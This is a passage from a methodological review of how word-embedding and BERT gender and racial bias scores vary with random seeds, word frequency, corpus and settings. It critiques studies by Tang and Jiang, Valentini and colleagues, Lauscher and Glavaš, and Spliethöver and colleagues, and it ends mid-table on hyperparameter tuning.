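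The seed also affects the scores of individual professions. In *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, Tang and Jiang (2022) had five copies of BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "___ is a nurse", and scored each profession by dividing the probability of *he* by that of *she*. Across 923 professions, the scores from two copies with different seeds correlated at only about 0.60. This correlation is not comparable with an ICC of 0.6 in Du and colleagues' study, because that ICC compares gender pairs for a single word.

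If each run's scores combine a pattern common to all seeds with independent noise, the reliability of an average over n runs is

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two runs. With r at 0.60, averaging six runs would give a reliability of 0.90. Averaging over seeds also helped in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models.

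Longer training does not necessarily stabilize the scores. Tang and Jiang tracked these scores in RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, through the second half of its training, long after its prediction error had levelled off. Over that period, the standard deviation of a profession's score was between 21% and 95% of its mean.

### Comparing models when the seed matters

Comparing single models can be misleading because bias scores can vary widely with the pretraining seed. Sellam and colleagues trained a classifier on top of each of their 25 models to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Their bias score was the correlation between the gender associations of 60 occupations and the proportions of men and women in those jobs. It ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 depending on the pretraining seed, while accuracy stayed at about 63%.

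Sellam and colleagues then trained each model further on text with randomly swapped gender pronouns, which lowered the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.26. The scores after this treatment ranged from 0.0 to 0.4, so a researcher comparing one treated model with one untreated model could easily have found no reduction. By comparing each model with its own treated version, they removed much of the seed variation and found a clear effect (p = 0.001).

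Researchers cannot pair SGNS and GloVe runs by seed, because the same seed number doesn't give the two algorithms a common starting point. They have to compare averages over independent runs. Sellam and colleagues had to do the same with another 25 models that they trained on the swapped text from the start. These scored 0.19, compared with 0.26 for the models that received the swapped text later. The difference looked significant when they allowed only for variation between seeds (p = 0.005), but not when they also allowed for the choice of occupations (p = 0.13), a source of uncertainty that they could reduce with a longer word list but not with more seeds.

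Differences between seeds can exceed differences between types of model. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* reports scores for five copies of BERT-large on StereoSet, a test that checks whether a model prefers stereotyped text. The overall scores, which also reward sensible language, spanned 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the test's public leaderboard, which included GPT-2, XLNet and BERT models of different sizes. A ranking based on one copy of each model could therefore change after retraining.

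The same paper describes fine-tuning each of the five copies 20 times on a sentence-similarity task. The resulting gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The published variance ratio suggests that the pretraining seed accounted for about 30% of the variance and the fine-tuning seed for most of the rest. Running several fine-tuning seeds on one published BERT model would therefore miss a substantial part of the uncertainty.

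### Whether the seed changes the bias itself

Van der Wal and colleagues note two possible explanations for these differences. The tests may be imprecise, or the seed may change how much bias a model learns. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) favour the first explanation in *PolyPythias*. They trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each, found large variation in gender bias scores, and attributed it to problems such as small test sets and badly written items.

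The small size of a test cannot fully explain the results for BERT-base. Aribandi and colleagues used CrowS-Pairs, a set of 1,508 sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. The five copies gave the stereotyped sentence the higher score in 57.1% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 2.8 points. If the seed affected each pair independently, the standard deviation should be at most about 1.3 points, and a value of 2.8 or more would occur by chance in fewer than one in a thousand experiments. The seed must have shifted many pairs in the same direction.

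Such a shift could be a real difference in bias, or it could come from something else the pairs have in common, such as the probability a model assigns to a particular group's name. In BERT-large, the standard deviation was only 1.7 points, which is not clearly above the limit. On StereoSet, BERT-base had a standard deviation of 0.7 points, within the limit of about 0.8, so there is no sign of a general shift on that test.

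## A word-frequency effect tested in 78 configurations

Averaging over seeds removes errors that differ from run to run, but every run on the same corpus starts from the same word counts. In the 2021 English Wikipedia, *he* occurs 11.8 million times and *she* 3.5 million times. If a word's frequency affects its cosines, a gender score contains an error that running more seeds would not reveal.

In *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings* (posted 2022, revised 2023), Valentini, Sosa, Fernandez Slezak and Altszyler trained SGNS, GloVe and fastText on 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia and found that pairs of frequent words tended to have higher cosine similarity than other pairs. They then trained the algorithms on the same words in random order, and checked in 78 configurations whether the pattern depended on the settings.

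### Shuffled text as a control

Frequent words might have similar vectors for a good reason, since many of them are general words that occur in all sorts of contexts. Shuffling the corpus removes that possibility. Each word still occurs as often as before, but chance alone decides which words surround it. The probability that w and c occur together is then the product of their separate probabilities, so for every pair

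PMI(w, c) = log [P(w) P(c) / (P(w) P(c))] = log 1 = 0

apart from sampling noise. *Nurse* has no more to do with *hospital* than with *gravel*. Noise may make a particular pair look related, but if the average cosine still rises with frequency over hundreds of pairs, meaning cannot be the cause. The pattern must be an artefact of how the algorithm handles word counts.

Researchers had already used shuffled text to study how word meanings change. *Time-Out* (2019), a paper in that field, states that a control condition should match the original in everything except the variable under study. *Survey of Computational Approaches to Lexical Semantic Change* (2018) reports that Dubossarsky, Weinshall and Grossman tested three proposed laws of semantic change on a shuffled historical corpus, where none should hold, and found all three again.

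The control has two limitations here. Shuffling keeps the spelling of words, so some of the similarity that remains in fastText may come from shared character sequences. Also, even if shuffled and ordinary text show effects of the same size, the causes may differ, so matching sizes would not establish how much of the pattern in ordinary text the artefact explains.

In *Matched-null testing of word embedding geometry*, Quigley (2026) trained skip-gram on 500 million words of Wikipedia and on three shuffled copies. He measured how much the neighbourhoods of nearby words overlapped beyond what the vectors' overall spread would produce. The shuffled copies reproduced 91% of this excess, but they did so through a few hubs, words that are neighbours of a great many others. In a sample of 2,000 words, the best-connected word had links to about 900 others after shuffling, compared with 74 before.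 Subtracting the score for shuffled text from the score for ordinary text would therefore be an unsafe correction.

### The settings in the grid

Valentini, Sosa and colleagues tried every combination of the following settings, which come from the comparison of algorithms by Levy and colleagues.

| Setting | Values | SGNS | fastText | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window size | 2, 5, 10 | Varied | Varied | Varied |
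| Context vectors | Added or not | Varied | Varied | Varied |
| Context smoothing | On or off | Varied | Varied | Does not apply |
| Negative samples | 1, 5, 15 | Varied | Varied | Does not apply |
| Configurations | | 36 | 36 | 6 |

Adding context vectors means using the sum of each word's two vectors, as GloVe normally does. Context smoothing makes a word's chance of being picked as a negative sample proportional to its count raised to the power 0.75, instead of to the count itself. A word 10,000 times as common as another is then picked only 1,000 times as often.

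They summarised each configuration with an error measure and compared the result with a control value. The control is needed because average cosines for different frequencies would never be exactly equal, even without distortion. Suppose the measure is the typical gap between the average cosine for one combination of frequencies and the average over all combinations. If individual cosines have a standard deviation of 0.058, as they do for random directions in 300 dimensions, averages over 500 pairs will vary by about 0.003 by chance. A gap of 0.05 would therefore be clear evidence of a frequency effect, but a gap of 0.003 would not. Randomly assigning the pairs to frequencies and repeating the calculation would give the control value directly.

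The frequency effect appeared in all 78 configurations, so no choice of window size or number of negative samples in this grid avoided it. The configurations all use the same corpus and one of three algorithms, so they are not independent confirmations of the effect, and only six of them test GloVe.

### Where the effect may come from

The grid helps to rule out one explanation for SGNS. On shuffled text PMI is zero, so without smoothing the target for every pair is −log k, where k is the number of negative samples. That is 0 for one sample, −1.6 for five and −2.7 for fifteen, whatever the frequency of either word. With smoothing, the target becomes

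w · c = 0.25 × log(count of c) + constant

A neighbour 1,000 times as frequent as another then has a target 1.7 higher. Smoothing, which is on by default in word2vec, therefore brings word frequency into what SGNS learns, even from meaningless text. But the effect also appeared with smoothing off, so smoothing can't fully explain it.

Uneven training is a more likely cause. Shuffling the text gives every word the same mix of neighbours on average, so training pulls all the word vectors in a common direction. A word with 10 million occurrences has about 1,000 times as many training examples as one with 10,000, before word2vec discards some occurrences of frequent words. The vectors of frequent words move first and end up close together, while those of rare words stay nearer their random starting points.

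An earlier experiment with CBOW, an algorithm the grid did not include, fits this account. In *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings*, Wilson and Schakel (2015) scattered a meaningless word at random through 482 million words of Wikipedia. They split the word into versions, each about half as frequent as the one before. The vectors for the six most frequent versions, down to roughly 38,000 occurrences, pointed in similar directions. The vectors for rarer versions, from about 19,000 occurrences down, were nearly at right angles to one another, as random vectors would be. Wilson and Schakel concluded that these versions had too few training examples for their vectors to converge on a direction.

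In SGNS, the frequency effect on shuffled text grew over the epochs. This also fits the explanation, because the starting vectors are random with respect to frequency and each epoch moves frequent words further than rare ones. A few more epochs would therefore not remove the effect, though very long training might shrink it once the rare words caught up. The explanation is incomplete, because the effect also appeared with one negative sample and no smoothing, where every target is zero and there is in theory no common direction to move towards.

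GloVe must produce the effect differently, because it trains on a table of counts. In shuffled text, the expected count of a pair is proportional to the product of the two words' frequencies, so its logarithm is a sum of one term for each word. GloVe's constants b and b′ could absorb both terms and leave nothing for the vectors to encode, but in practice they don't. Quigley found that GloVe vectors from shuffled text spread over the equivalent of only 11 of their 300 dimensions, compared with 256 for skip-gram, and suggests that the GloVe vectors lie along a curve from rare words to frequent ones.

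One reason may be that GloVe ignores pairs with a count of zero. Suppose two rare words have an expected count of 0.01. With a window of ten, the smallest possible count above zero is 0.1, so whenever GloVe fits this pair, it uses a count at least ten times the expected one. This excess mainly affects rare pairs. The constants cannot correct for it because it depends on both words together.

The grid left out the embedding dimension and the number of epochs, either of which could change the size of the effect. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues used 300 dimensions. At 50, the typical cosine between random directions is more than twice as large, so a gap of a given size would stand out less. The effect grows during SGNS training at some settings, but it may grow at different rates with windows of 2 and 10, and it may not grow at all in fastText.

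The results also don't carry over to language models such as BERT. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found that cosines between BERT's vectors underestimate the similarity of frequent words, compared with people's judgements.

### From similarity to gender bias

A gender score is the difference between a word's cosines with *he* and *she*, so the frequency effect would cancel if the two pronouns were equally common. But *he* is more common than *she*, so a frequent word can have a higher cosine with *he* for that reason alone.

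Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2022) looked for this in five shuffled copies of Wikipedia in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, a companion study with some of the same researchers. They scored 222,144 words by average cosine with eight female words minus average cosine with eight male words, and averaged each word's score over the five copies. Although the shuffled text contained no associations, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences leaned clearly male in both SGNS and GloVe, and the lean increased with frequency. Rare words leaned female in GloVe and slightly male in SGNS. Scores calculated from PMI, without any embedding, leaned slightly male at every frequency but showed no clear trend.

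The word lists probably contribute to this. In the published counts, a typical male word is about three times as frequent as a typical female one (comparing geometric means). About four fifths of that gap comes from one pair, *his* with 9.6 million occurrences and *hers* with 5,706. In three of the eight pairs, the female word is more frequent. Dropping *his* and *hers* would bring the two lists much closer in frequency, although *he* would still be more than three times as common as *she*.

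### Lowering the frequency of *he*

Shuffling shows that word frequency can produce a gender score even in meaningless text. To measure how much it can alter scores in meaningful text, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues left Wikipedia in its original order and reduced the occurrences of *he* from more than 10 million towards 10,000. They retrained each algorithm on the reduced corpora and scored words by their cosine with *she* minus their cosine with *he*, so a positive score means that a word leans female. The words came from the Glasgow Norms, in which people had rated 5,553 English words from feminine to masculine. The researchers kept 4,384, excluding words with several meanings and any whose frequency had changed too much between the corpora.

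The scores moved up or down as *he* became rarer. Some changed sign, and in some pairs of words the more female-leaning word became the more male-leaning one. GloVe was the most sensitive. Its frequent words moved towards whichever pronoun was more common, and its rare words moved towards the less common one. The following invented cosines show how this can reverse both the sign and the order.

| Word scored | Cosine with the common pronoun | Cosine with the rare pronoun | Score if *he* is common | Score if *she* is common |
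|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent word | 0.30 | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rare word | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

SGNS and fastText responded differently. When the researchers instead cut the occurrences of *she* from 3.5 million to 10,000 and left *he* almost unchanged, GloVe again placed frequent words closer to the more common pronoun, and SGNS again showed the effect in frequent words. FastText's results differed from those in the first experiment, and the researchers had no hypothesis to explain why.

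If the frequency gap between *he* and *she* affects GloVe's bias scores more than SGNS's, the difference between the two algorithms' scores will depend on the size of that gap in the corpus. Two researchers who used the same settings on different corpora could then rank the algorithms differently, even if the corpora contained the same stereotypes.

The experiment probably overstates the influence of frequency alone, because the researchers lowered a pronoun's count by deleting random sentences that contained it. Reducing *he* to 10,000 occurrences removes up to 15% of the corpus of 78 million Wikipedia sentences, much of it presumably from biographies of men. It also removes any *his* and *him* in those sentences. A larger share of the remaining sentences containing *engineer* are then about women or no one in particular, and this change in content alters the word's vector. A rise in the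 bias score may therefore reflect a real change in the text.

Wilson and Schakel's method would separate the two. They replaced some of a word's occurrences with a made-up word and left the sentences in place. Doing this to *he* would lower its frequency while leaving almost every other word's context as it was. With CBOW, they found that a word's vector gradually changes direction as its frequency changes, even when its contexts stay the same, so some of the shift in gender scores would very likely remain. They used one set of hyperparameters and did not measure bias.

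The gender experiment also ran only at default settings. Valentini and colleagues defend this choice in the companion study by arguing that bias has no ground truth. The 78 configurations cover similarity between words of different frequencies, not gender scores. The frequency effect appeared in all of them, so gender scores are probably somewhat distorted at other settings too, but the size of the distortion is unknown. A setting that halved the effect on similarity could matter a lot to someone measuring bias.

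### When frequency can mislead the association test

WEAT has more protection than the score of a single word. Suppose frequency adds an amount g to each cosine that depends only on how common the two words are. For target words x and y and attribute words a and b, the contribution to the test statistic is

g(x, a) − g(x, b) − g(y, a) + g(y, b)

This error is zero if the targets x and y are equally frequent or if the attributes a and b are. A researcher can therefore reduce it by matching word frequencies within either pair, for example by choosing mathematics and arts words that are about equally common.

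Tests with names and pleasant words often fail on both counts. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) used WEAT to measure anti-Black bias in 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. They trained a 100-dimensional CBOW model on tweets from all the areas, continued training it separately on each area's tweets, and averaged five repetitions. Areas with higher WEAT scores also had higher average scores on the Implicit Association Test. The correlation was 0.23 and barely changed after controlling for poverty, education, population and region.

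Controlling for how often Black names occurred relative to White names reduced the association to 0.06, which was no longer significant. Positive words are more common in English than negative ones, and word2vec tends to place frequent words near each other. In areas where few Black people live, Black names are rare on Twitter, so their vectors lie closer to those of unpleasant words regardless of what people write about them. Areas with more racial resentment in surveys had lower WEAT scores in the raw results, which was an early warning sign.

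van Loon and colleagues conclude that name frequency explains all five of the associations they had found between WEAT and measures of racial animus. That is convincing for implicit bias but less so for residential segregation. Its coefficient was −0.12 with the control for name frequency, exactly what it had been with the standard controls, when it counted as significant. Name frequency and WEAT scores overlap so much in these data that adding one makes the estimate for the other less precise, and a loss of significance can come from that alone.

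## Rankings of algorithms at default settings

Word frequency may also explain why algorithms differ in the associations they produce for people's names. Lauscher and Glavaš found that GloVe vectors trained on English Wikipedia associated African-American names with unpleasant words, while CBOW and fastText vectors did not. They concluded that anyone who wants fair word vectors should choose the algorithm carefully. But studies of untuned algorithms differ on which one to avoid. On a similar test, Borah and colleagues found a stronger association in word2vec than in GloVe.

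### Four algorithms on English Wikipedia

Lauscher and Glavaš ran all ten tests that Caliskan and colleagues had designed. Besides CBOW, GloVe and fastText, they included Dict2vec, which also learns from dictionaries and treats two words as strongly related if each appears in the other's definition. Its vocabulary lacked most of the names in the tests. In the table, "ns" marks scores they report as not significant at the 5% level.

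| Targets; attributes | CBOW | GloVe | fastText | Dict2vec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.67 | 1.35 |
| Instruments, weapons; pleasant, unpleasant | 1.38 | 1.45 | 1.55 | 1.66 |
| European-American, African-American names; pleasant, unpleasant (three versions) | −0.36 to −0.28 (ns) | 1.16 to 1.40 | −0.18 to −0.09 (ns) | – |
| Male, female names; career, family | 1.78 | 1.75 | 1.83 | – |
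| Mathematics, arts; male, female | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.48 |
| Science, arts; male, female | 0.39 (ns) | 1.28 (ns) | 1.30 | 1.30 |
| Mental, physical disease; temporary, permanent | 1.55 | 1.35 | 1.72 | 1.69 |
| Young, old people's names; pleasant, unpleasant | 0.09 (ns) | 1.17 | −0.61 (ns) | – |

GloVe differs from the other two mainly on the race and age tests. On the race tests, it scored 1.4 to 1.8 higher than CBOW. The three race tests share some words, so their results are not fully independent. On the six tests unrelated to race or age, fastText had the highest average (1.56), followed by GloVe (1.40) and CBOW (1.26). Someone looking for the least biased algorithm would therefore reject GloVe on some tests and fastText on others.

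Lauscher and Glavaš suggest that fastText may be more resilient to bias because it builds vectors partly from character sequences and so relies less on which words occur together, but their scores give this little support. CBOW uses no character sequences, yet its race scores were even lower than fastText's, and fastText scored higher than both CBOW and GloVe on all six tests just mentioned. Lauscher and Glavaš also remark that Dict2vec has larger bias effects, and suggest that its dictionary training spreads associations between related words. But on the five tests that could be run on Dict2vec, it averaged 1.50 and fastText averaged 1.51.

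A better explanation would involve something that CBOW and fastText share and GloVe lacks, and that mainly affects the race and age tests. Word frequency is one possibility, since Valentini, Sosa and colleagues found that it can shift estimates of ethnic bias as well as gender bias. African-American names are probably rarer in Wikipedia than European-American ones, and unpleasant words are rarer than pleasant ones, so GloVe's tendency to group rare words could link African-American names with unpleasant words regardless of the articles' content. GloVe's use of summed vectors is another possibility, but Lauscher and Glavaš tested neither explanation.

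They also report the significance of one GloVe score inconsistently. In their table, they mark the 1.28 for science and the arts as not significant, but in the text they describe GloVe as biased on all the tests. Lauscher and Glavaš also list the same score without the mark when they compare corpora. The mark is almost certainly a mistake, because with eight words in each target set, a random regrouping gives an effect size of 1.28 or more only about 1% of the time. GloVe's lower score of 1.16 on mathematics and the arts, a test of the same size, counts as significant.

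### Settings that Lauscher and Glavaš do not report

Lauscher and Glavaš give no embedding dimension, window size, number of epochs or random seed. They also don't say whether they trained or downloaded the vectors. Readers therefore cannot check whether the algorithms ran under comparable settings, or even at their defaults.

Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) state that they used only Wikipedia for GloVe, but a later tool from the same research group hints that they may have used a mixed corpus. *DebIE* (Friedrich, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) supplies three sets of 300-dimensional vectors for measuring bias, one each from CBOW, GloVe and fastText. Its GloVe file is one that Stanford trained on Wikipedia and a newswire archive. If Lauscher and Glavaš had used that file in 2019, its vectors for names would have come partly from news reports, and their comparison would have changed the corpus along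 with the algorithm.

They did check the effects of changing the distance measure and the corpus. Replacing the cosine with Euclidean distance changed no fastText score by more than about 0.1. The effect of changing the corpus depended heavily on the test. GloVe's race scores stayed between 1.1 and 1.6 on Wikipedia, Common Crawl and a collection of tweets, so the high scores on Wikipedia are unlikely to have come from one unusual training run. On mathematics and the arts, the three algorithms' scores on Wikipedia differed by at most 0.14, but GloVe's score fell from 1.2 on Wikipedia to −0.2 on tweets.

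Lauscher, Takieddin and colleagues (2020), in *AraWEAT*, scored ready-made vectors from Arabic Wikipedia, which allows a direct comparison between changing the algorithm and changing the dimension. They expected more bias in longer vectors but saw no marked difference between 100 and 300 dimensions on three of four tests, including the one on science and the arts. On that test, however, one version of the skip-gram vectors scored −0.49 at 100 dimensions and 0.13 at 300, a change of 0.62. At 300 dimensions CBOW scored −0.38, which is 0.51 below skip-gram. Skip-gram therefore scores above this CBOW model at 300 dimensions but below it at 100. None of these scores is significant, and each comes from a single set of vectors, so all the differences could be due to chance.

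### Seed ranges for word2vec, GloVe and fastText

Borah and colleagues trained the CBOW variant of word2vec, GloVe and fastText on a Wikipedia sample of 46 million words. They repeated their WEAT tests with three seeds, which Lauscher and Glavaš apparently did not do, and they report each algorithm's highest and lowest score on eight tests.

On European-American and African-American names, word2vec scored highest, between 0.59 and 0.64, and GloVe scored about 0.40. Lauscher and Glavaš instead found that GloVe had by far the highest race scores of the three algorithms and CBOW had the lowest.

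On five of the eight tests, none of the three algorithms' ranges overlapped, so their order on those tests is unlikely to be due to the seed.

| Test | Algorithms whose ranges over three seeds overlap |
|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | None |
| Instruments, weapons | fastText and word2vec |
| European-American, African-American names | None |
| Male, female names | GloVe and word2vec |
| Mathematics, arts | None |
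| Science, arts | None |
| Mental, physical disease | GloVe and word2vec |
| Young, old people's names | None |

If the algorithm made no difference and all nine scores on a test came from the same distribution, they would fall into three separate groups, one for each algorithm, in only 6 of 1,680 equally likely arrangements, or about 0.4% of the time. The eight tests are not independent, because they use the same nine sets of vectors, but five clean separations are still far more than changing the seed could plausibly produce. The evidence is weaker for any single pair of algorithms, since three runs of each would separate by chance one time in ten.

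Scores vary with the dimension of the vectors as well as the seed. When Rai and Awekar changed the dimension of their CBOW vectors, the score on the race test had a standard deviation of 0.33. Word2vec's lead over GloVe on that test was about 0.2, so a different dimension could erase or reverse it, even if every seed at the original dimension gave the same order. Borah and colleagues do not state which settings they used for the WEAT runs. Their code page, *Stability of WEMs*, describes how they prepared the text but omits those settings too.

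Their ranking of fastText as the most stable algorithm doesn't indicate how it would rank on bias, because embeddings with stable neighbours can have high or low bias scores.

### Other differences between the studies

All three studies used English Wikipedia, but they did not train on the same text or prepare it in the same way.

| | Lauscher and Glavaš | Borah and colleagues | Rai and Awekar |
|---|---|---|---|
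| Wikipedia text | Date not reported | Sample of 46 million words, October 2017 | Articles from November 2022 |
| Preparation | Not reported | Lower case; no stop words; no words with fewer than five occurrences | Cleaned with a standard extraction tool |
| Race tests | Three | One | One |
| Dimension | Not reported | Not reported for WEAT | 20 to 1,000 |
| Runs per algorithm | Apparently one | Three seeds | One at each dimension |

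Removing stop words, the very common words that many programs discard, can remove pronouns that gender tests use. Borah and colleagues took their stop words from NLTK, a widely used language toolkit, whose list includes *he*, *him*, *his*, *she*, *her* and *hers*. These are three of the eight male words and three of the eight female words in the test on mathematics and the arts. Borah and colleagues can't have vectors for these pronouns, so their version of the test must use only the remaining five pairs, such as *brother* and *sister*. Lower-casing affects the names test because it merges *Bill*, one of the male names, with the word for an invoice.

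Corpus size matters most for rare names. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues used 1.2 billion words of Wikipedia. A name that occurs 100 times in that corpus would occur about four times in a sample of 46 million words, and a cutoff of five occurrences would remove it. Names just above the cutoff would have vectors based on very few sentences. This could weaken GloVe's race score in the smaller corpus, but it does not explain why word2vec's score was higher there than on the full Wikipedia.

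Corpus size can affect bias scores. In the Arabic study, Lauscher and colleagues trained 300-dimensional CBOW vectors on news from each of eight years. With 300,000 sentences per year, they found no significant association between gender and mathematics or the arts in any year. With a million sentences per year, they found a significant association in three of the eight years, with effect sizes between 0.92 and 0.97. A ranking of algorithms on a small corpus may therefore partly reflect how quickly each algorithm learns from limited text.

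### The same algorithm in different studies

The race results show how far the scores of one algorithm can move from study to study.

| Study | CBOW | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Lauscher and Glavaš | −0.36 to −0.28 | 1.16 to 1.40 |
| Borah and colleagues | 0.59 to 0.64 | About 0.40 |
| Rai and Awekar, mean over seven dimensions | 0.76 | Not tested |

The low CBOW scores in the first row are probably due to some difference besides the dimension, such as the window, the number of epochs, the preparation of the text or the list of names. Rai and Awekar's seven CBOW models had a mean score of 0.76 and a standard deviation of 0.33, so none of them can have scored below −0.05.

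The results for fastText on male and female names are even further apart. Lauscher and Glavaš obtained 1.83 and Borah and colleagues about 1.89, but Rai and Awekar's average was −0.49. Borah and colleagues label the attributes of this test as pleasant and unpleasant words. They probably meant career and family words, since a score of 1.89 would otherwise be surprising.

The difference between 1.83 and 1.89 could come from the standard deviation formula, since with 16 names, dividing by 15 instead of 16 turns 1.89 into 1.83. The difference between 1.83 and −0.49 is 2.32, more than half the full range of the effect size. In Lauscher and Glavaš's comparison, CBOW, GloVe and fastText differed by only 0.08 on this test. So replacing one research group's fastText vectors with another's changes the result far more than replacing the algorithm within one group's comparison.

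A mismatch in letter case might contribute to fastText's near-zero scores. If the training text is in lower case and the test looks up *John* with a capital letter, CBOW has no vector for the name and the program reports a missing word. FastText builds a vector from the name's character sequences, so the test continues and the error can go unnoticed. Rai and Awekar do not report whether they changed the case of their text. A mismatch could not be the whole explanation, because their fastText models also scored close to zero on mathematics and the arts, where the words are ordinary lower-case ones.

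### Liberal and conservative news as a test of accuracy

These comparisons cannot show which algorithm is right. If GloVe gives 1.2 and CBOW gives −0.3 for the same text, GloVe may have exaggerated an association or CBOW may have missed one. In *No Word Embedding Model Is Perfect*, Spliethöver, Keiff and Wachsmuth (2022) tried to settle this kind of question with a prediction that did not depend on the embeddings. Psychologists have found that conservatives report more prejudice towards groups that challenge traditional values, and that liberals place more weight on social equality. Spliethöver and colleagues reasoned that news from conservative outlets should therefore contain more social bias than news from liberal ones, and that a good embedding method should detect the difference.

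They collected 520,798 articles from 47 American news sites, published between 2010 and 2021, and sorted the sites by the political ratings of the website AllSides. Conservative sites supplied 145,725 articles, liberal sites 285,398 and neutral sites the rest. They then compared four methods:

- The baseline was word2vec's skip-gram variant, which they trained separately on each group of articles.
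- FRAGE trains a language model against a second network that tries to distinguish rare words from common ones. The model learns to defeat it, which makes the vectors less dependent on word frequency.
- For the fine-tuned version of BERT, they trained the published model further on the articles and then gave it each word on its own, without a sentence.
- For the averaged version, they gave the published BERT model every sentence that contained a word and averaged the vectors it produced for that word.

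They measured bias with WEAT, subtracted the liberal score from the conservative one, and treated a larger positive difference as greater accuracy. They also computed the rank correlation between each method's cosine similarities and people's ratings of word similarity on two standard tests.

| Method | Word similarity, lowest to highest | Gender difference | Ethnicity difference | Religion difference |
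|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.381 | 0.038 | −0.600 |
| FRAGE | 0.46 to 0.57 | 0.131 | 0.103 | 0.015 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.25 to 0.48 | 0.396 | −0.182 | −0.431 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.62 to 0.77 | 0.036 | 0.010 | 0.040 |

Fine-tuned BERT ranks first for gender bias, FRAGE for ethnicity and averaged BERT for religion. All the differences are small compared with the theoretical maximum of 4.

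Spliethöver and colleagues are inconsistent about which direction they expect. In one sentence they write that liberal articles should have positive scores and conservative articles negative ones, which would make a large negative difference the best result and rank word2vec first on religion and fine-tuned BERT first on ethnicity. That sentence is probably a mistake, because their ranking and later analysis both assume that conservative articles should score higher. This assumption also fits the usual meaning of WEAT, where a positive gender score links men with careers.

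### A baseline that did not learn word meanings

Word2vec's results on word similarity are a more serious problem. Its cosines had essentially no relation to human similarity ratings, with correlations between −0.03 and 0.07. Its nine WEAT scores, one for each combination of three groups of articles and three kinds of bias, all lie between about −0.30 and 0.30. Meaningless vectors would also give scores of this size, since random associations for two groups of 25 words produce scores with a standard deviation of 0.29.

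The settings do not explain the failure. Spliethöver and colleagues trained 300-dimensional vectors for five epochs with a window of five words, according to their appendix. Du and colleagues used the same values on Reddit posts and obtained mostly consistent gender scores across seeds.

Spliethöver and colleagues suggest that word2vec had too little text to train on. That is doubtful, because FRAGE also started from scratch on the same articles and reached correlations of at least 0.46. Word2vec also didn't do consistently better on the liberal articles, although they outnumbered the neutral ones by more than three to one. An error in training, or in matching words to their vectors for the tests, seems more likely.

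Word2vec learned almost nothing, yet it came second on both gender and ethnicity, ahead of two methods whose vectors did capture word meanings. A high rank is therefore weak evidence that a method measures bias accurately. The winning gender difference of 0.396 is only 0.015 larger than word2vec's, whereas the difference between two random scores has a standard deviation of about 0.4 with 25 words in each group and about 0.7 with eight.

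Spliethöver and colleagues point out that for every kind of bias, at least one of the three newer methods did better than word2vec. This could easily happen by chance. If all four methods were equally accurate, at least one of the three would beat word2vec 75% of the time on any one kind of bias, and 42% of the time on all three kinds if the results were independent. Showing that the newer methods are an improvement would require a comparison with a working word2vec model.

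The failed word2vec baseline also inflates the differences between algorithms. For the same articles and the same kind of bias, the highest and lowest scores from the four methods differed by 0.84 on average. Leaving out word2vec reduces this to 0.46, which is still more than twice the average difference of 0.20 between conservative and liberal articles. Their warning against interpreting a single WEAT value on its own therefore still applies without word2vec.

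The comparison of the remaining three methods was also uneven. To save time, Spliethöver and colleagues ran FRAGE for 500 epochs instead of the 4,000 in the code they adapted, and raised the batch size from 80 to 600. They fine-tuned BERT for four epochs in every case and acknowledge that other choices might change the results. The averaged version of BERT relies on a model trained mostly on other text, and its scores barely depended on which articles supplied the sentences. For religion, it scored 0.479 on liberal articles, 0.486 on neutral and 0.519 on conservative. This version had the best word similarity of the four methods but the smallest gender difference, so a researcher would choose it by the first criterion but not by the second.

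The prediction itself may be wrong for news, because surveys of conservatives and liberals do not measure what news sites publish, and a site's rating may not apply to every article. Spliethöver and colleagues add that the two sides may use different words for the same group, such as *immigrant* and *alien*, so a fixed word list could miss some of the bias. Comparing vectors directly with people's beliefs requires fewer assumptions. *When do Word Embeddings Accurately Reflect Surveys on our Beliefs About People?* (Joseph and Morgan, 2020) did this for publicly available embeddings and found much closer agreement with surveys on gender than on race. The untuned comparisons of CBOW and GloVe also contradict each other most clearly on race.

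## What tuning changes in a comparison, and what to tune for

Studies of word embeddings disagreed about accuracy before they disagreed about bias. In 2014 Baroni and colleagues found that word2vec consistently beat older methods based on counting words, while other experiments found the two about equal on analogies. Levy and colleagues suspected that settings explained much of the disagreement. They gave both kinds of method the same design choices wherever they could, then tuned each one.

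### Count-based and neural methods with the same design choices

Their two count-based methods both start from a table of positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI). One uses each word's row directly as its vector, with an entry for every word in the vocabulary. The other, SVD, compresses each row to 500 numbers. The two "neural" methods, SGNS and GloVe, also use 500 dimensions, although GloVe works from counts too.

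Several features that people regarded as part of word2vec turned out to be settings that other methods could adopt. Using k negative samples, for example, lowers the SGNS target for every word pair by log k. One can do the same to a PPMI table by replacing each entry with

max(PMI(w, c) − log k, 0)

One can apply context smoothing to the counts before calculating PMI. Random window sizes and discarding frequent words only affect how a program reads the text, so any method can use them. GloVe cannot use negative samples or smoothing.

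Levy and colleagues trained one set of vectors for every combination of settings on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia. This gave 72 sets for PPMI, 432 for SVD, 144 for SGNS and 24 for GloVe. They tested all 672 on six collections of word pairs that people had rated for similarity, and on two collections of analogies. The table shows the average of their published correlations with human ratings across the six similarity tests, using a window of two words.

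| Settings | PPMI | SVD | SGNS | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
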